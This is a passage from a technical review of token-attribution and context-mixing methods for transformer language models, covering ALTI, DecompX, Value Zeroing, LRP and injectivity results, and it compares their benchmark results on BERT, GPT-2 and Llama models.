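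The deletion tests offer some support for this account. Ferrando and colleagues tested both lengths with only the first normalisation and GlobEnc, which includes both normalisations. On SST-2 with BERT, comprehensiveness rises from 0.134 to 0.174 with GlobEnc. GlobEnc does better in ten of the twelve combinations, though sometimes only slightly. So the second normalisation seems to help methods based on length, even when they are judged by deletion. Since the two sets of figures come from separate tables, small differences may not mean much.

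Even so, the increase from 0.134 to 0.174 is much smaller than the increase from −0.21 to 0.77 in the correlation with saliency. The choice of test probably explains much of this. A rank correlation counts every token, whereas the deletion tests use only the top half of the ranking and depend heavily on the few highest-ranked tokens. If two rankings of ten tokens agree on the top two but reverse the other eight, their rank correlation is −0.02, about what unrelated rankings would give. Yet deleting the top 10% or 20% removes the same tokens under both rankings. If the first normalisation mostly disturbs the order of unimportant tokens, it can greatly reduce the correlation with saliency while worsening the deletion results only moderately.

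### Agreement with gradients or deletion

The choice of test also affects which method looks better. Modarressi and colleagues support GlobEnc mainly by showing that it agrees with gradient times input. But on SST-2, ALTI scores higher than gradient times input on comprehensiveness, the deletion test (0.317 against 0.199). If the deletion test is right, a method can improve on gradient times input only by ranking tokens differently, and Modarressi and colleagues' test would count that difference as an error.

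Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, argue against such tests in general. They compared rollout with five attribution methods on DistilBERT, using 500 examples from each of five datasets, and measured agreement with a rank correlation based on pairs of tokens. Rollout correlated with the others at only 0.05 to 0.27, but the established methods hardly agreed with each other either. Two approximations of the same theoretical quantity, SHAP, correlated at 0.04 to 0.18. If two versions of one method can disagree this much, low agreement with either is weak evidence against a new method.

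Neely and colleagues' examples also show that a low correlation can hide agreement. For one film review, nearly all the methods highlighted the word "technically", yet the average correlation between their rankings was 0.01. Neely and colleagues recommend asking people whether an explanation fits their intuition. This tests whether the explanation is plausible, but a model may rely on words no person would choose.

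Deletion seems the better test here because it checks what the model does without the words, but the result can depend on which measure is used. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Each can also conflict with infidelity, which measures how accurately the scores predict changes in the model's output. ALTI would be weak on infidelity because its scores are never negative, so they can't predict that deleting a word will make the model more confident.

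Deletion also tests only the final scores for one position, [CLS], and many different sets of contribution matrices could rank the same few words highest there. ALTI's success on this test therefore doesn't show that its matrices correctly describe how much each position keeps of its own word at layer 6, which one must know to interpret an attention map from layer 7.

### Unnatural texts

A film review without its most important words is often text that no one would write. The model's confidence may then drop because the input is strange as well as because information is missing.

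Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, illustrate this with a model that learns to classify single words by sentiment. Replacing a word with BERT's placeholder gives the model an input that never occurred in its training data for this task. Its answer then depends largely on arbitrary factors such as the random starting weights, so any importance score based on that answer partly measures those factors.

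They removed random tokens from texts in five ways and found that the method affected accuracy. For BERT on SST-2, setting a token's embedding to zero reduced accuracy by up to 10 points more than inserting the placeholder did. They then trained new models on both ordinary texts and copies with most tokens removed. These models lost only 0.7 points of accuracy on ordinary texts and handled missing words much better.

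The new training also changed which explanation method scored better. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, Hase and colleagues compared LIME with Anchors, which searches for a set of words that nearly always preserves the prediction. With ordinary models, Anchors had the better (lower) sufficiency, at 11.9 points against 20.0 for LIME. With the new models, LIME did better, at 27.1 against 31.0 for Anchors. Ferrando and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuned models, so some of ALTI's lead could be due to the same problem.

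A complete reversal seems less likely for ALTI. Anchors had looked better than LIME on sufficiency but much worse on comprehensiveness, while ALTI leads on both. The two measures also produce very different unnatural texts, since comprehensiveness mostly removes a few words and sufficiency mostly keeps only a few. To explain ALTI's lead, an artefact would have to favour it on both kinds of text, across three models.

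*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) proposes replacing important words with others that keep the text natural. For an instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma, texts with erased or masked words often differed detectably from normal input, while texts with replaced words did not. But the new words can add new evidence. If "great" replaces "terrible", the prediction changes partly because of "great".

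An explanation can also score high in deletion tests without correctly describing the model's inner workings. Hase and colleagues tried random sets of words and kept the best, and this beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that changing only a model's confidence on the shortened texts can inflate both measures, while its predictions and explanations for the original texts stay the same. Although nobody manipulated the models in ALTI's tests, the result means that the measures depend on how a model treats incomplete texts, which may have little to do with how it processes complete ones.

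### What the classifier reads

Like GlobEnc, ALTI measures contributions only up to the final [CLS] vector, before the classifier, so it gives the same scores for every class. Ferrando and colleagues list this as a limitation. Suppose token A contributes (4, 0) to the final vector and token B contributes (0, 1). ALTI gives A 80% and B 20%, even if the classifier uses only the second number and the prediction therefore depends entirely on B.

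This makes ALTI's lead over gradients surprising, since gradients do take the classifier into account. ALTI probably did better because every test used a model fine-tuned to choose between two classes. Fine-tuning pushes the last vector to represent mainly what the classifier needs, so the tokens that contribute most to the vector are usually also the ones that decide the class. A model that predicts the next word uses the same last vector to score tens of thousands of candidates, so a single set of contributions can't explain why it scored one word above another. Ferrando and other colleagues later developed ALTI-Logit to explain these differences.

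## 2022 to 2026: the feed-forward layer, the prediction and models that generate text

GlobEnc and ALTI don't split the feed-forward layer by token. They reduce each token's part to a single number before passing it to the next layer, and they stop at the last hidden vector, before the model makes its prediction. Their first tests covered only encoder models. Later methods removed most of these limits, but each still relies on an assumption about how far a position's vector belongs to the word at that position. Two versions of one 2023 method differ only in that assumption, so comparing them is a useful way to test it.

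### Carrying each token's part through the network

Rollout multiplies numbers, so it loses track of which directions of a vector each token supplied. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, keep the vectors instead. They write the hidden vector at position $i$ after layer $l$ as a sum with one part for every input token $k$:

$$h_i^{l}=\sum_k h_{i\leftarrow k}^{l}.$$

Before the first layer, each position holds only its own token's part. Attention then moves the parts separately. With the attention weights held fixed, the part of token $k$ in the attention output at position $i$ is

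$$\sum_h\sum_j\alpha^{h}_{i,j}\,h_{j\leftarrow k}^{l-1}\,W_V^{h}W_O^{h}.$$

In the earlier example, GlobEnc credited tokens A and B equally for the vector (1, 1), although the next head used only the first number, which came from A. DecompX keeps A's part, (1, 0), separate from B's part, (0, 1). The head turns B's part into zero, so B gets no credit.

Layer normalisation splits as before, with a fixed divisor. The feed-forward layer is harder because of its activation function $f$, which isn't linear. DecompX replaces $f$ with a straight line from the origin to the point the model actually reached. If $\zeta$ is the total that enters the function and $\zeta_k$ is the part from token $k$, that token's part of the output is

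$$\zeta_k\,\frac{f(\zeta)}{\zeta}.$$

These parts always add up to $f(\zeta)$. In the first section's example, tokens A and B supplied 3 and −2 to the function $\max(0,\zeta)$. The total, the output and the slope of the line are all 1, so A's part is 3 and B's is −2.

The sum is right, but the division of credit is a convention. If B supplies −4 instead, the total is −1 and both the output and the slope are 0. Both tokens get nothing, although B is the reason the output is 0 rather than 3. (Kobayashi and colleagues also extended their own analysis to feed-forward blocks in 2023.)

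Finally, DecompX sends the parts of the [CLS] vector through the classifier. Each input token gets a score for every class, which can be negative, and the scores for a class add up to the model's output for it. To make the totals match, Modarressi and colleagues also divide the learned constants among the tokens, giving more to parts that are long and point along the constant. This hardly affects the ranking of tokens, but it sets the zero point between words that support a class and words that count against it.

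DecompX also computes how much of each position's vector at layer 6 came from that position's own token, which in principle is the figure needed to interpret an attention map from layer 7. However, the published tests check only the final scores for the prediction.

### The classifier's share of the gain

Modarressi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on SST-2, MNLI, HateXplain and QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences. They replaced the highest-scoring tokens with BERT's mask token, at several masking rates, and measured how much the probability of the predicted class fell. The table gives the average drop, so higher is better.

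| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| GlobEnc with the feed-forward layer | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| DecompX without the feed-forward layer | 0.494 | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.546 |
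| DecompX without the classifier | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |

DecompX performs best on all four tasks by a wide margin. ALTI also outperforms GlobEnc on all four, in a test by GlobEnc's own developers. Including the feed-forward layer helps, but the benefit varies by task. Leaving it out of DecompX worsens its result by 0.133 on SST-2 and by almost nothing on QNLI.

Surprisingly, the last row shows that DecompX without the classifier does worse than ALTI on two of the four tasks, and worse than GlobEnc on SST-2. Comparing this row with GlobEnc plus the feed-forward layer gives the fairest estimate of the gain from carrying vectors instead of multiplying numbers. The gain is between 0.026 and 0.058 on three tasks, but on SST-2 the score is worse by 0.038. Modarressi and colleagues conclude that rollout loses information, which must be true, but on these figures the lost information matters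 little. Their comparison may understate the benefit of carrying vectors, since without the classifier they rank the parts by length, which did much worse than distance in the ALTI experiments.

The classifier probably matters so much partly because including it gives the scores a sign. If a review is negative overall but calls the acting "clever", an unsigned method may mask "clever" early, which makes the model more confident that the review is negative. DecompX first masks only the words that support the prediction. On SST-2 this lowers accuracy to 40.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the remaining words often support the opposite class. With ALTI's ranking, accuracy falls only to 57.7%.

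None of the competing methods had this advantage. Modarressi and colleagues scored even the gradient methods by the length of each token's vector, which is never negative. A signed sum of gradient times input would have been a more demanding baseline.

In a separate test that avoids some of these problems, Modarressi and colleagues trained new BERT models on only the top-scoring 20% of each SST-2 text. The models reached 92.2% accuracy with DecompX's selection, 88.3% with ALTI's and 72.4% with GlobEnc's. Like the prompt-shortening results for GlobEnc, these results show that the selected words help predict the label, but not that the original model relied on them.

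### Removing one value vector

In *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023) measure mixing without splitting anything. Their method, Value Zeroing, sets the value vector of one token to zero in every head of a layer and computes the layer's output again. If $h_i$ is the original output at position $i$ and $h_i^{\neg j}$ is the output without the value vector of position $j$, the score is

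$$C_{i,j}=1-\cos\!\left(h_i^{\neg j},\,h_i\right).$$

The queries and keys stay as they were, so the attention weights don't change. Deleting the whole vector would change the weights, making it unclear whether the output changed because the token's content was missing or because the heads attended differently. The altered vector then passes through both normalisations and the feed-forward layer without approximation.

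Value Zeroing handles the case that DecompX fails on. If token A contributes 3 and token B contributes −4, removing B raises the function's output from 0 to 3, so the method detects B's influence. It has the opposite weakness when tokens duplicate each other. If A and B each contribute (1, 0) and the position holds nothing else, removing either one shortens the vector without changing its direction, so both score zero.

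The main limitation of Value Zeroing for studying token identity is that it never removes the residual connection. The score $C_{i,i}$ covers only a position's attention to itself, not the old vector that the residual connection carries forward. The method can therefore rank the other tokens, but it can't measure how much of a position's vector is still its own. Mohebbi and colleagues left the residual connection intact on purpose. They object that it dominates the context-mixing ratio of Kobayashi and colleagues, and that the vector it carries already contains context from the layers below. This is a fair caution about the 18.8% figure, which describes one layer's step and not the accumulated mixture.

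The main test uses the grammar sentences described earlier, in which a cue such as "pictures" determines the form of a masked verb. Value Zeroing gave the cue words more weight across BERT's layers than the other measures of mixing did. The single-layer matrices from ALTI and GlobEnc didn't identify the cues well.

Mohebbi and colleagues then tested whether the cue scores highly in the same layers where a probe can best identify singular or plural from the masked position. The correlation across layers was 0.65 for Value Zeroing in pretrained BERT, 0.52 for the lengths of the weighted vectors, and −0.01 for both GlobEnc and ALTI. Twelve layers are too few to show whether the first two correlations differ.

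Gradient times input had a correlation of −0.96, because it highlighted the cue only in the lower layers. Mohebbi and colleagues take this as evidence that gradients are unreliable within layers, but the result can also be read more charitably. They took the gradient with respect to each layer's own vectors. Once the masked position has collected the plural from "pictures", the prediction no longer needs the vector at the position of "pictures", so the gradient there should fall. On this reading, the gradient shows where the information is at a given layer, while Value Zeroing shows which positions that layer is drawing on.

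A third test combined the layers by rollout and compared the scores with blank-out, as Abnar and Zuidema had done.

| Method | Correlation with blank-out, pretrained BERT | Correlation with blank-out, fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Lengths of the weighted vectors | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

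Value Zeroing ranks first, but its correlation of 0.31 is still weak. GlobEnc's scores had correlated at 0.77 with saliency on SST-2, but here they are unrelated to the effect of removing words.

Modarressi and colleagues got a different result. When they fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2 and MNLI and masked many words at once, the rollout of Value Zeroing performed poorly. They blame rollout and also criticise the blank-out test for removing only one word at a time. In "The movie was great and amusing", removing either adjective may change nothing because the other remains. They concede that the different tasks may also have contributed. Another possible reason is the missing residual share, since multiplying across layers requires either ignoring it or assuming a value for it.

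### From a vector to a predicted word

To explain why a model wrote "has" and not "have", we need to know what contributed to the difference between its scores, or logits, for the two words. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, calculate these contributions from the running sum of embedding, attention and feed-forward outputs in decoder models. A word's logit is the product of the final sum and a column of numbers learned for that word. This product can be calculated separately for each term in the sum, which gives the amount that term adds to the logit.

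Each attention step also splits by position, in the way Kobayashi and colleagues had shown. Let $\Delta^{l}_{j}$ be the amount that the vector at position $j$ adds to the logit through the attention step of layer $l$. We then need to decide which input words should get the credit, and Ferrando and colleagues tried two answers:

$$\text{Logit: } \sum_l\Delta^{l}_{s},\qquad \text{ALTI-Logit: } \sum_l\sum_j \Delta^{l}_{j}\,M^{l-1}_{j,s}.$$

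The Logit version attributes everything position $s$ adds to the logit to the word at $s$, as if every position kept its token identity through all the layers. ALTI-Logit first divides each position's contribution among the input words, using $M^{l-1}$, the product of ALTI's contribution matrices for the layers below. The entry $M^{l-1}_{j,s}$ is the estimated share of word $s$ in the vector at position $j$. In the paper's example, two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The word "upon" supplied half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so it gets 5 + 1 = 6.

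The tests use sentences in which a known word determines the right form of the next word. The score is the mean reciprocal rank of the known word, which is 1 if it always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second.

| What decides the next word | Average distance in tokens | GPT-2 Small, Logit | GPT-2 Small, ALTI-Logit | GPT-2 XL, Logit | GPT-2 XL, ALTI-Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner before a noun ("these children") | 1 | 0.737 | 0.646 | 0.655 | 0.539 |
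| Determiner with an adjective in between | 2.1 | 0.951 | 0.807 | 0.932 | 0.615 |
| Name that decides "himself" or "herself" | 3.2 | 0.827 | 0.964 | 0.790 | 0.974 |
| Subject, with a distracting noun before the verb | 3.9 | 0.802 | 0.949 | 0.873 | 0.945 |
| Subject in natural sentences, nearest group | 8 | 0.558 | 0.641 | 0.564 | 0.638 |
| Subject in natural sentences, farthest group | 16.4 | 0.454 | 0.566 | 0.418 | 0.625 |

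Attribution methods that assume tokens keep their identity do better than methods that account for mixing when the deciding word is one or two tokens away, and worse when it is farther. Ferrando and colleagues emphasise the result at longer distances and suggest that accounting for mixing helps with long contexts. The result at short distances is just as interesting, because in "these children" only "these" indicates that a plural should follow, so a method that ranks another word above it has made a mistake.

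ALTI-Logit can make this mistake even if it estimates mixing correctly. Suppose the vector at "these" is half "these" and half the preceding verb, and adds 10 to the logit difference in favour of "children". If the plural comes entirely from the half that belongs to "these", that word should get all 10, but ALTI-Logit gives it 5 because it uses the same shares for every prediction. Fixed shares can't describe how a vector is used when it holds a lot of context but the next step takes mostly the position's own word from it. The loss is larger in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, possibly because a longer product of matrices spreads the credit more widely.

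The figures for natural sentences need a correction. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) found that the test had taken the first subject in the sentence as the right answer, even when the verb belonged to another subject. With the proper subjects, ALTI-Logit scored about 0.81 on GPT-2 Small instead of roughly 0.60. The paper didn't retest the version that assumes token identity, so the gap in those two rows is uncertain. The rows with short artificial sentences show a gap in the same direction.

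ALTI-Logit also leaves part of the logit unattributed, because it records how much each feed-forward step adds at the last position but doesn't trace that amount back to any word. The untraced part can be important. Ferrando and colleagues themselves found a single unit in a feed-forward layer that raises the logits of singular nouns relative to plural ones after "this" or "that". The determiner clearly causes this effect, but its score doesn't include it.

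### Translation

Ferrando and colleagues extended ALTI to machine translation in 2022 as ALTI+. A translation model has an encoder that reads the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation. The decoder attends both to its own earlier words and to the encoder's vectors. ALTI+ scores these two inputs together to show whether a translated word depends on the source sentence or mostly on the translation so far.

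The 2023 paper compares its logit updates with the distance measure from ALTI+ on 508 German and English sentence pairs, in which people had marked which words translate each other. For a six-layer model, alignments from attention weights had an error rate of 48.6%, those from the distance measure 38.8% and those from the logit updates 26.0%. All these alignments use each encoder position to represent its own source word. If the encoder had mixed the words beyond recognition, no such method could match the human markings this well. So, at least for translating a word, the decoder seems to take mainly that position's word from an encoder position.

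### Routes through the model

*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) uses ALTI's measure for a different purpose, to trace the main routes by which information reaches the model's last vector. It represents the model as a graph whose nodes are the vectors at each position after each attention step and after each whole layer. Every vector is a sum of incoming vectors: one from each position through each attention head, one from the residual connection and, at the end of a layer, one from the feed-forward step. As in ALTI, an incoming vector scores higher the closer it is to the sum. The algorithm starts from the last vector and keeps the incoming edges whose share exceeds a threshold, such as 3%. It repeats this for the nodes those edges come from until it reaches the model's input.

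The feed-forward layer poses no problem in this graph, because its output is a single edge within one position and doesn't need to be split by token. The drawback is that the nodes represent positions rather than words, so an edge from position 5 at layer 10 shows only that the vector there mattered to the vector above it. Finding out which words that vector contains information from requires following the graph further down.

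Ferrando and Voita compared their routes with those found by patching, in which researchers copy an internal vector from one run of the model into another and observe the effect on the prediction. In one task, GPT-2 Small completes a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. The routes consisted largely of attention heads that patching had already identified, plus several that are active whatever the task. The researchers removed these general heads by subtracting the routes for similar sentences with three different names. Their method took about 5 seconds for a batch of 50 examples, while an automated patching method took 8 minutes. *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual models that uses both techniques, notes that finding the routes doesn't require matched pairs of sentences, but that the routes tend to be larger and less specific.

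Two properties of the algorithm limit what we can infer about words from the routes. Each edge's importance is relative to the vector directly above it, so a route may lead to something that makes up much of that vector but doesn't affect the prediction. The algorithm also applies its threshold to each edge separately, and mixing tends to produce many weak edges. If a vector receives 2% from each of 50 sources, a threshold of 3% removes all 50 edges and therefore the vector's whole content.

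### Passing the prediction's score backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the score of the predicted word and passes it backwards through the model as credit. At a linear step, each input gets credit in proportion to what it contributed. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a number with a credit of 8, they get 6 and 2. At an activation function, the credit passes through unchanged. The standard version for transformers, as Arras and colleagues describe it, also treats the attention weights and the normalisation divisors as constants.

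These are the same simplifications that DecompX makes, and they turn the network into a chain of matrices. For an input embedding $e_k$ and an output column $u$, the credit of token $k$ in a chain without branches is

$$e_k\,M_1M_2\cdots M_L\,u .$$

DecompX multiplies this chain from the left and LRP from the right. The argument still holds with residual connections and attention, which add more routes to the sum. The two methods should therefore give a prediction's input tokens the same scores, apart from the learned constants. LRP needs less computation because it follows one prediction, while DecompX follows a part for every pair of tokens but also gives the composition of every hidden vector along the way.

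AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, no longer treats the attention weights as constants. It splits the credit equally between an attention weight and the value it multiplies, then passes the weight's half back through the softmax to the query and the key. A token can thus receive credit for directing attention to another token, a contribution that the exact split of the attention block leaves out. The equal division is again a convention, since a product has no natural division between its factors.

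Arras and colleagues compared the methods on 29,000 natural sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject. The table gives the subject's mean reciprocal rank among the input tokens, for sentences where the model chose the right verb form.

| Model | ALTI-Logit | LRP | AttnLRP | Gradient length | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.808 | 0.706 | 0.634 | 0.551 | 0.360 |
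| GPT-2 XL | 0.852 | 0.754 | 0.658 | 0.546 | 0.360 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.623 | 0.533 | 0.814 | 0.366 | 0.326 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.557 | 0.622 | 0.764 | 0.311 | 0.326 |
| BERT-base | – | 0.637 | 0.705 | 0.718 | 0.149 |

Among decoder models, ALTI-Logit performs best on GPT-2, but the order reverses on Llama 3, where AttnLRP is best by a wide margin. Arras and colleagues couldn't explain this, since the two model designs are similar in most respects. (They didn't adapt ALTI-Logit to BERT, which normalises at different points.) The reversal is a reason for caution when using tests on GPT-2 to choose a method for a current model.

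One clue is that ALTI-Logit gave high scores to the special token that marks the beginning of the text in five example sentences for Llama-3.2-1B. Abnar and Zuidema had warned that rollout favours the first tokens in decoder models. On a second measure in the same test, ALTI-Logit ranked the subject among the top two tokens in 86.7% of sentences for GPT-2 Small and 69.0% for Llama-3.2-1B. Together, the two measures imply that the subject ranked first in 66% to 75% of the GPT-2 Small sentences. If the beginning token always took one of the top two places in Llama-3.2-1B, the subject would have to outrank every other word to take the other, so 69% is about what we would expect. The same calculation doesn't explain the whole drop for Llama-3.2-3B, where the figure is 61.4% but the GPT-2 XL results would lead us to expect at least 74%.

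### Words the model has written itself

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Each word they write becomes part of the input for the next, so an answer may depend on the prompt mostly through the reasoning in between. Scoring only the prompt's direct influence on the answer misses this indirect influence.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, pass the credit on. They take any existing attribution method and apply it to every generated token, set negative scores to zero, and scale each token's scores to add up to 1. In practice they work with whole sentences to save computation. If row $t$ of the matrix $A$ holds the scores of all earlier tokens for token $t$, the total influence along all paths is

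$$A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=A\,(I-A)^{-1}.$$

The sum has finitely many terms because no token can depend on a later one. Suppose a model writes one word of reasoning, which depends 80% on prompt word P and 20% on prompt word Q. The answer then depends 10% on P, 30% on Q and 60% on the word of reasoning. Q has three times as much direct influence on the answer as P. When the indirect influence through the word of reasoning is included, P's total is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58 and Q's is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42.

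This applies the arithmetic of rollout to successive words instead of successive layers. Its advantage over rollout is that a generated word enters the model again as an ordinary input embedding, so there is no doubt about which word it is. But like rollout, it can give earlier words credit for a later step that didn't depend on them. If the prompt words "capital" and "France" lead the model to write "Paris", and "Paris" later leads it to write "city", "France" gets a share of the credit for "city", even though the second step depends only on the fact that Paris is a city. Walker and Ewetz present the graph as a structured abstraction and don't claim that it describes the model's internal computation. They report that it made several attribution methods more faithful on multi-step reasoning tasks.

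Newer methods still use rollout as a component. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* that methods designed for encoders transfer poorly to models that generate text, which need a separate attribution for every word. Their method multiplies a rollout score, weighted by the lengths of the value vectors, by two other measures. One is the curvature of the prediction around the input, which can reveal influence where the gradient is zero. The other is the change in the prediction when a token is masked. Plain attention rollout came last on all four models in their comparison.

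That test was hard for rollout. Each text put an irrelevant story before a scientific passage containing the answer, so a method that favours early tokens will do badly. The score was the credit given to relevant words in the passage minus the credit given to the story. The best methods score above 1, which shouldn't be possible if each method's credit adds up to 1 as described, so the order of the methods is more informative than their scores. The comparison includes neither ALTI-Logit nor Information Flow Routes.

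Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) include an ALTI-type method in *Tracing the Evidence*, which compares their own method, VTRACE, with seven others on models that reason about images. The others include rollout, Information Flow Routes and AttnLRP. They remove or restore the highest-scoring tokens step by step and measure the probability the model assigns to its original response. On MMStar, a set of questions about images, VTRACE did best, and AttnLRP did better than Information Flow Routes and rollout. When the test ranked image and text tokens together, AttnLRP also did worse than FlashTrace, another method that passes credit through generated words.

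Yuan and colleagues give an example of how much the weak paths matter. In a picture of an officer, the patch with the cap ranks near the bottom by direct influence on the response. Following only the strongest path moves it into the top third, and adding up all paths moves it to second. This supports the concern that a threshold on single edges can lose most of the evidence.

VTRACE also makes the assumption that Brunner and colleagues criticised in 2019. It measures the direct influence of one token on another by averaging, over all layers, how strongly the vector at the first token's position affects the update at the second's, and it credits the result to the first token. In the deep layers, that vector also contains information from other tokens. Adding up paths between tokens may partly make up for this, but the averaging discards the order of the layers. The total therefore includes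 paths on which a position receives information at layer 30 and passes it on at layer 5, which the model cannot do.

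## 2024 to 2026: token identity in large decoder models

Most measurements of mixing come from BERT and may not carry over to decoders, the type of model behind today's chatbots. BERT's training favours last-layer vectors that represent the original words, whereas a decoder is trained to predict the next token. At the end of "She moved to New York", the last-layer vector at "York" should represent the words that could follow, and should keep information about "York" only as far as it helps the prediction.

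In the six-layer models that Voita and colleagues studied, the model trained to predict the next word lost information about the current word as it gained information about the next one. The encoder of a translation model lost much less information about the current word, presumably because the translation still depends on the exact words. Changing the training task altered the vectors far more than changing the random starting weights did. Later studies looked at much larger decoders, with billions of parameters.

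### Token erasure

The tokeniser of Meta's decoder model Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which has a meaning related to the word. Because each position in a decoder can attend only to itself and earlier positions, the last piece is the first position where information from all four can be combined. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) tested how much information about the contributing tokens remains in the vector at that position.

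They trained linear probes on every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. Each probe takes a single hidden vector and picks a token from the model's whole vocabulary, which is 32,000 tokens for Llama-2-7b and 128,000 for Llama-3-8b. This is much harder than the test in which a linear map recovered 93% of BERT's tokens from about 58 candidates. For each layer, one probe predicts the token at the same position, three predict the tokens one, two and three places earlier, and one predicts the next token. They trained the probes on 428,000 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of mixed text.

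On new text from the Pile, the probes for current and earlier tokens in Llama-2-7b became gradually less accurate with depth, while the probe for the next token became more accurate. Voita and colleagues had found the same pattern in small models.

The loss is much more abrupt at the last token of a name. Feucht and colleagues used prompts about well-known subjects, such as "Star Wars", and kept the 5,063 that Llama-2-7b completed correctly. At "Wars", the probes could read both "Wars" and "Star" at first, but their accuracy on both collapsed within the early layers. The first and middle tokens of names did not show this collapse. When a name was a single token, the preceding token remained readable almost every time, so the effect seems to depend on several tokens forming a unit. The same collapse occurred at the last tokens of ordinary words that the tokeniser splits, and also in Llama-3-8b.

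Feucht and colleagues found that names were about as rare as the other test sequences in the probes' training data, so a shortage of names probably doesn't explain the result. A shortage would also have hurt the probes at the first and middle tokens.

Llama-2-7b had answered every one of these prompts correctly, so it must have used the names, and "Star" and "Wars" must have contributed despite their "erasure". The early layers probably replace the two tokens with a representation of the film series, from which the probes can no longer read the parts. If a head at layer 20 attends to "Wars", it is best read as retrieving something about *Star Wars*, and an attribution method should credit the name as a whole. Adding up the scores of the name's tokens would do this, provided the method assigned those scores correctly.

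Erasure is less useful for finding such units in a text. Feucht and colleagues scored stretches of text by how far the probes' confidence in the tokens inside them fell between layers 1 and 9, subtracting any fall for tokens just outside. In 500 Wikipedia articles, they found about 1,800 recurring sequences this way for Llama-2-7b. Of these, 44.9% were split words or names, but they covered less than 2% of all the split words and names in the articles. For Llama-3-8b, only 5% of the sequences were split words or names, although others, such as "gold medalists", look like plausible units. So we can't assume that every name merges this way. The study also covers only two models from one family.

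### Different texts, different vectors

In October 2025, Nikolaou and colleagues published a theorem that at first seems to contradict erasure. They proved that a decoder's last hidden vector determines the entire text before it, including every token. Let $r(s;\theta_T)$ be the vector at the last position for the text $s$, where $\theta_T$ stands for the model's weights after $T$ steps of training. Then, with probability one,

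$$s\neq s'\;\Longrightarrow\; r(s;\theta_T)\neq r(s';\theta_T).$$

A function is injective if it never sends two inputs to the same output. The theorem covers decoders with a finite vocabulary and a limited text length. Training must start from random weights drawn from a continuous distribution, such as a normal distribution, and take a finite number of gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Every component must also be real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. The activation function GELU meets this condition, but $\max(0,x)$ doesn't because it has a corner at zero.

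The proof starts with two different texts and considers the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the weights:

$$h(\theta)=\lVert r(s;\theta)-r(s';\theta)\rVert^2 .$$

Since $h$ is real-analytic, it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, $x^2-y$ is zero along a curve in the plane, and a random point has zero probability of landing on that curve. A single setting of the weights that gives the two texts different vectors rules out the first possibility. If the texts differ in their last token, one can switch off everything except the embeddings. If they differ earlier, one can set a single head so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first difference and copies it. There are only finitely many pairs of texts, so the set of weights that give any pair the same vector also has no volume.

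The weights still avoid these sets with probability one after any finite number of training steps. Nikolaou and colleagues show that a gradient step is itself a real-analytic map, and that it can't send a region of positive volume into a set of zero volume. A collision remains possible if someone builds it in deliberately, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding.

The researchers also looked for collisions in trained models. They took 100,000 texts from sources such as Wikipedia and a collection of Python code, and compared the last vectors of all 5 billion pairs. They counted a distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found none. For Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through the layers and 0.620 after the last layer. In a second test, they took the ten texts with the closest vectors and extended each with every token in the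 vocabulary. For Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, this gave about 343 billion pairs, and again they found no collisions.

### How little a difference the theorem needs

The theorem guarantees that two vectors differ, but not by how much. If changing a word altered only the ninth decimal place of one number in the vector, the vector would still determine the word. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) points out that the number of texts of a given length is finite, while their vectors lie in a continuous space with many dimensions and plenty of room to keep them apart. The paper therefore measures how far apart the closest vectors are and how little a vector can move per changed token.

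The theorem also treats vectors as exact real numbers, which computers don't store. In Llama-3.1-8B, the last vector has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total. Choosing one token from the vocabulary takes about 17 bits, so there are more possible texts of 3,900 tokens than possible vectors, and some of those texts must share a vector. The exact result therefore can't hold for the stored vectors of long texts. This doesn't conflict with the tests on real text, because nearly all possible texts of that length would be gibberish.

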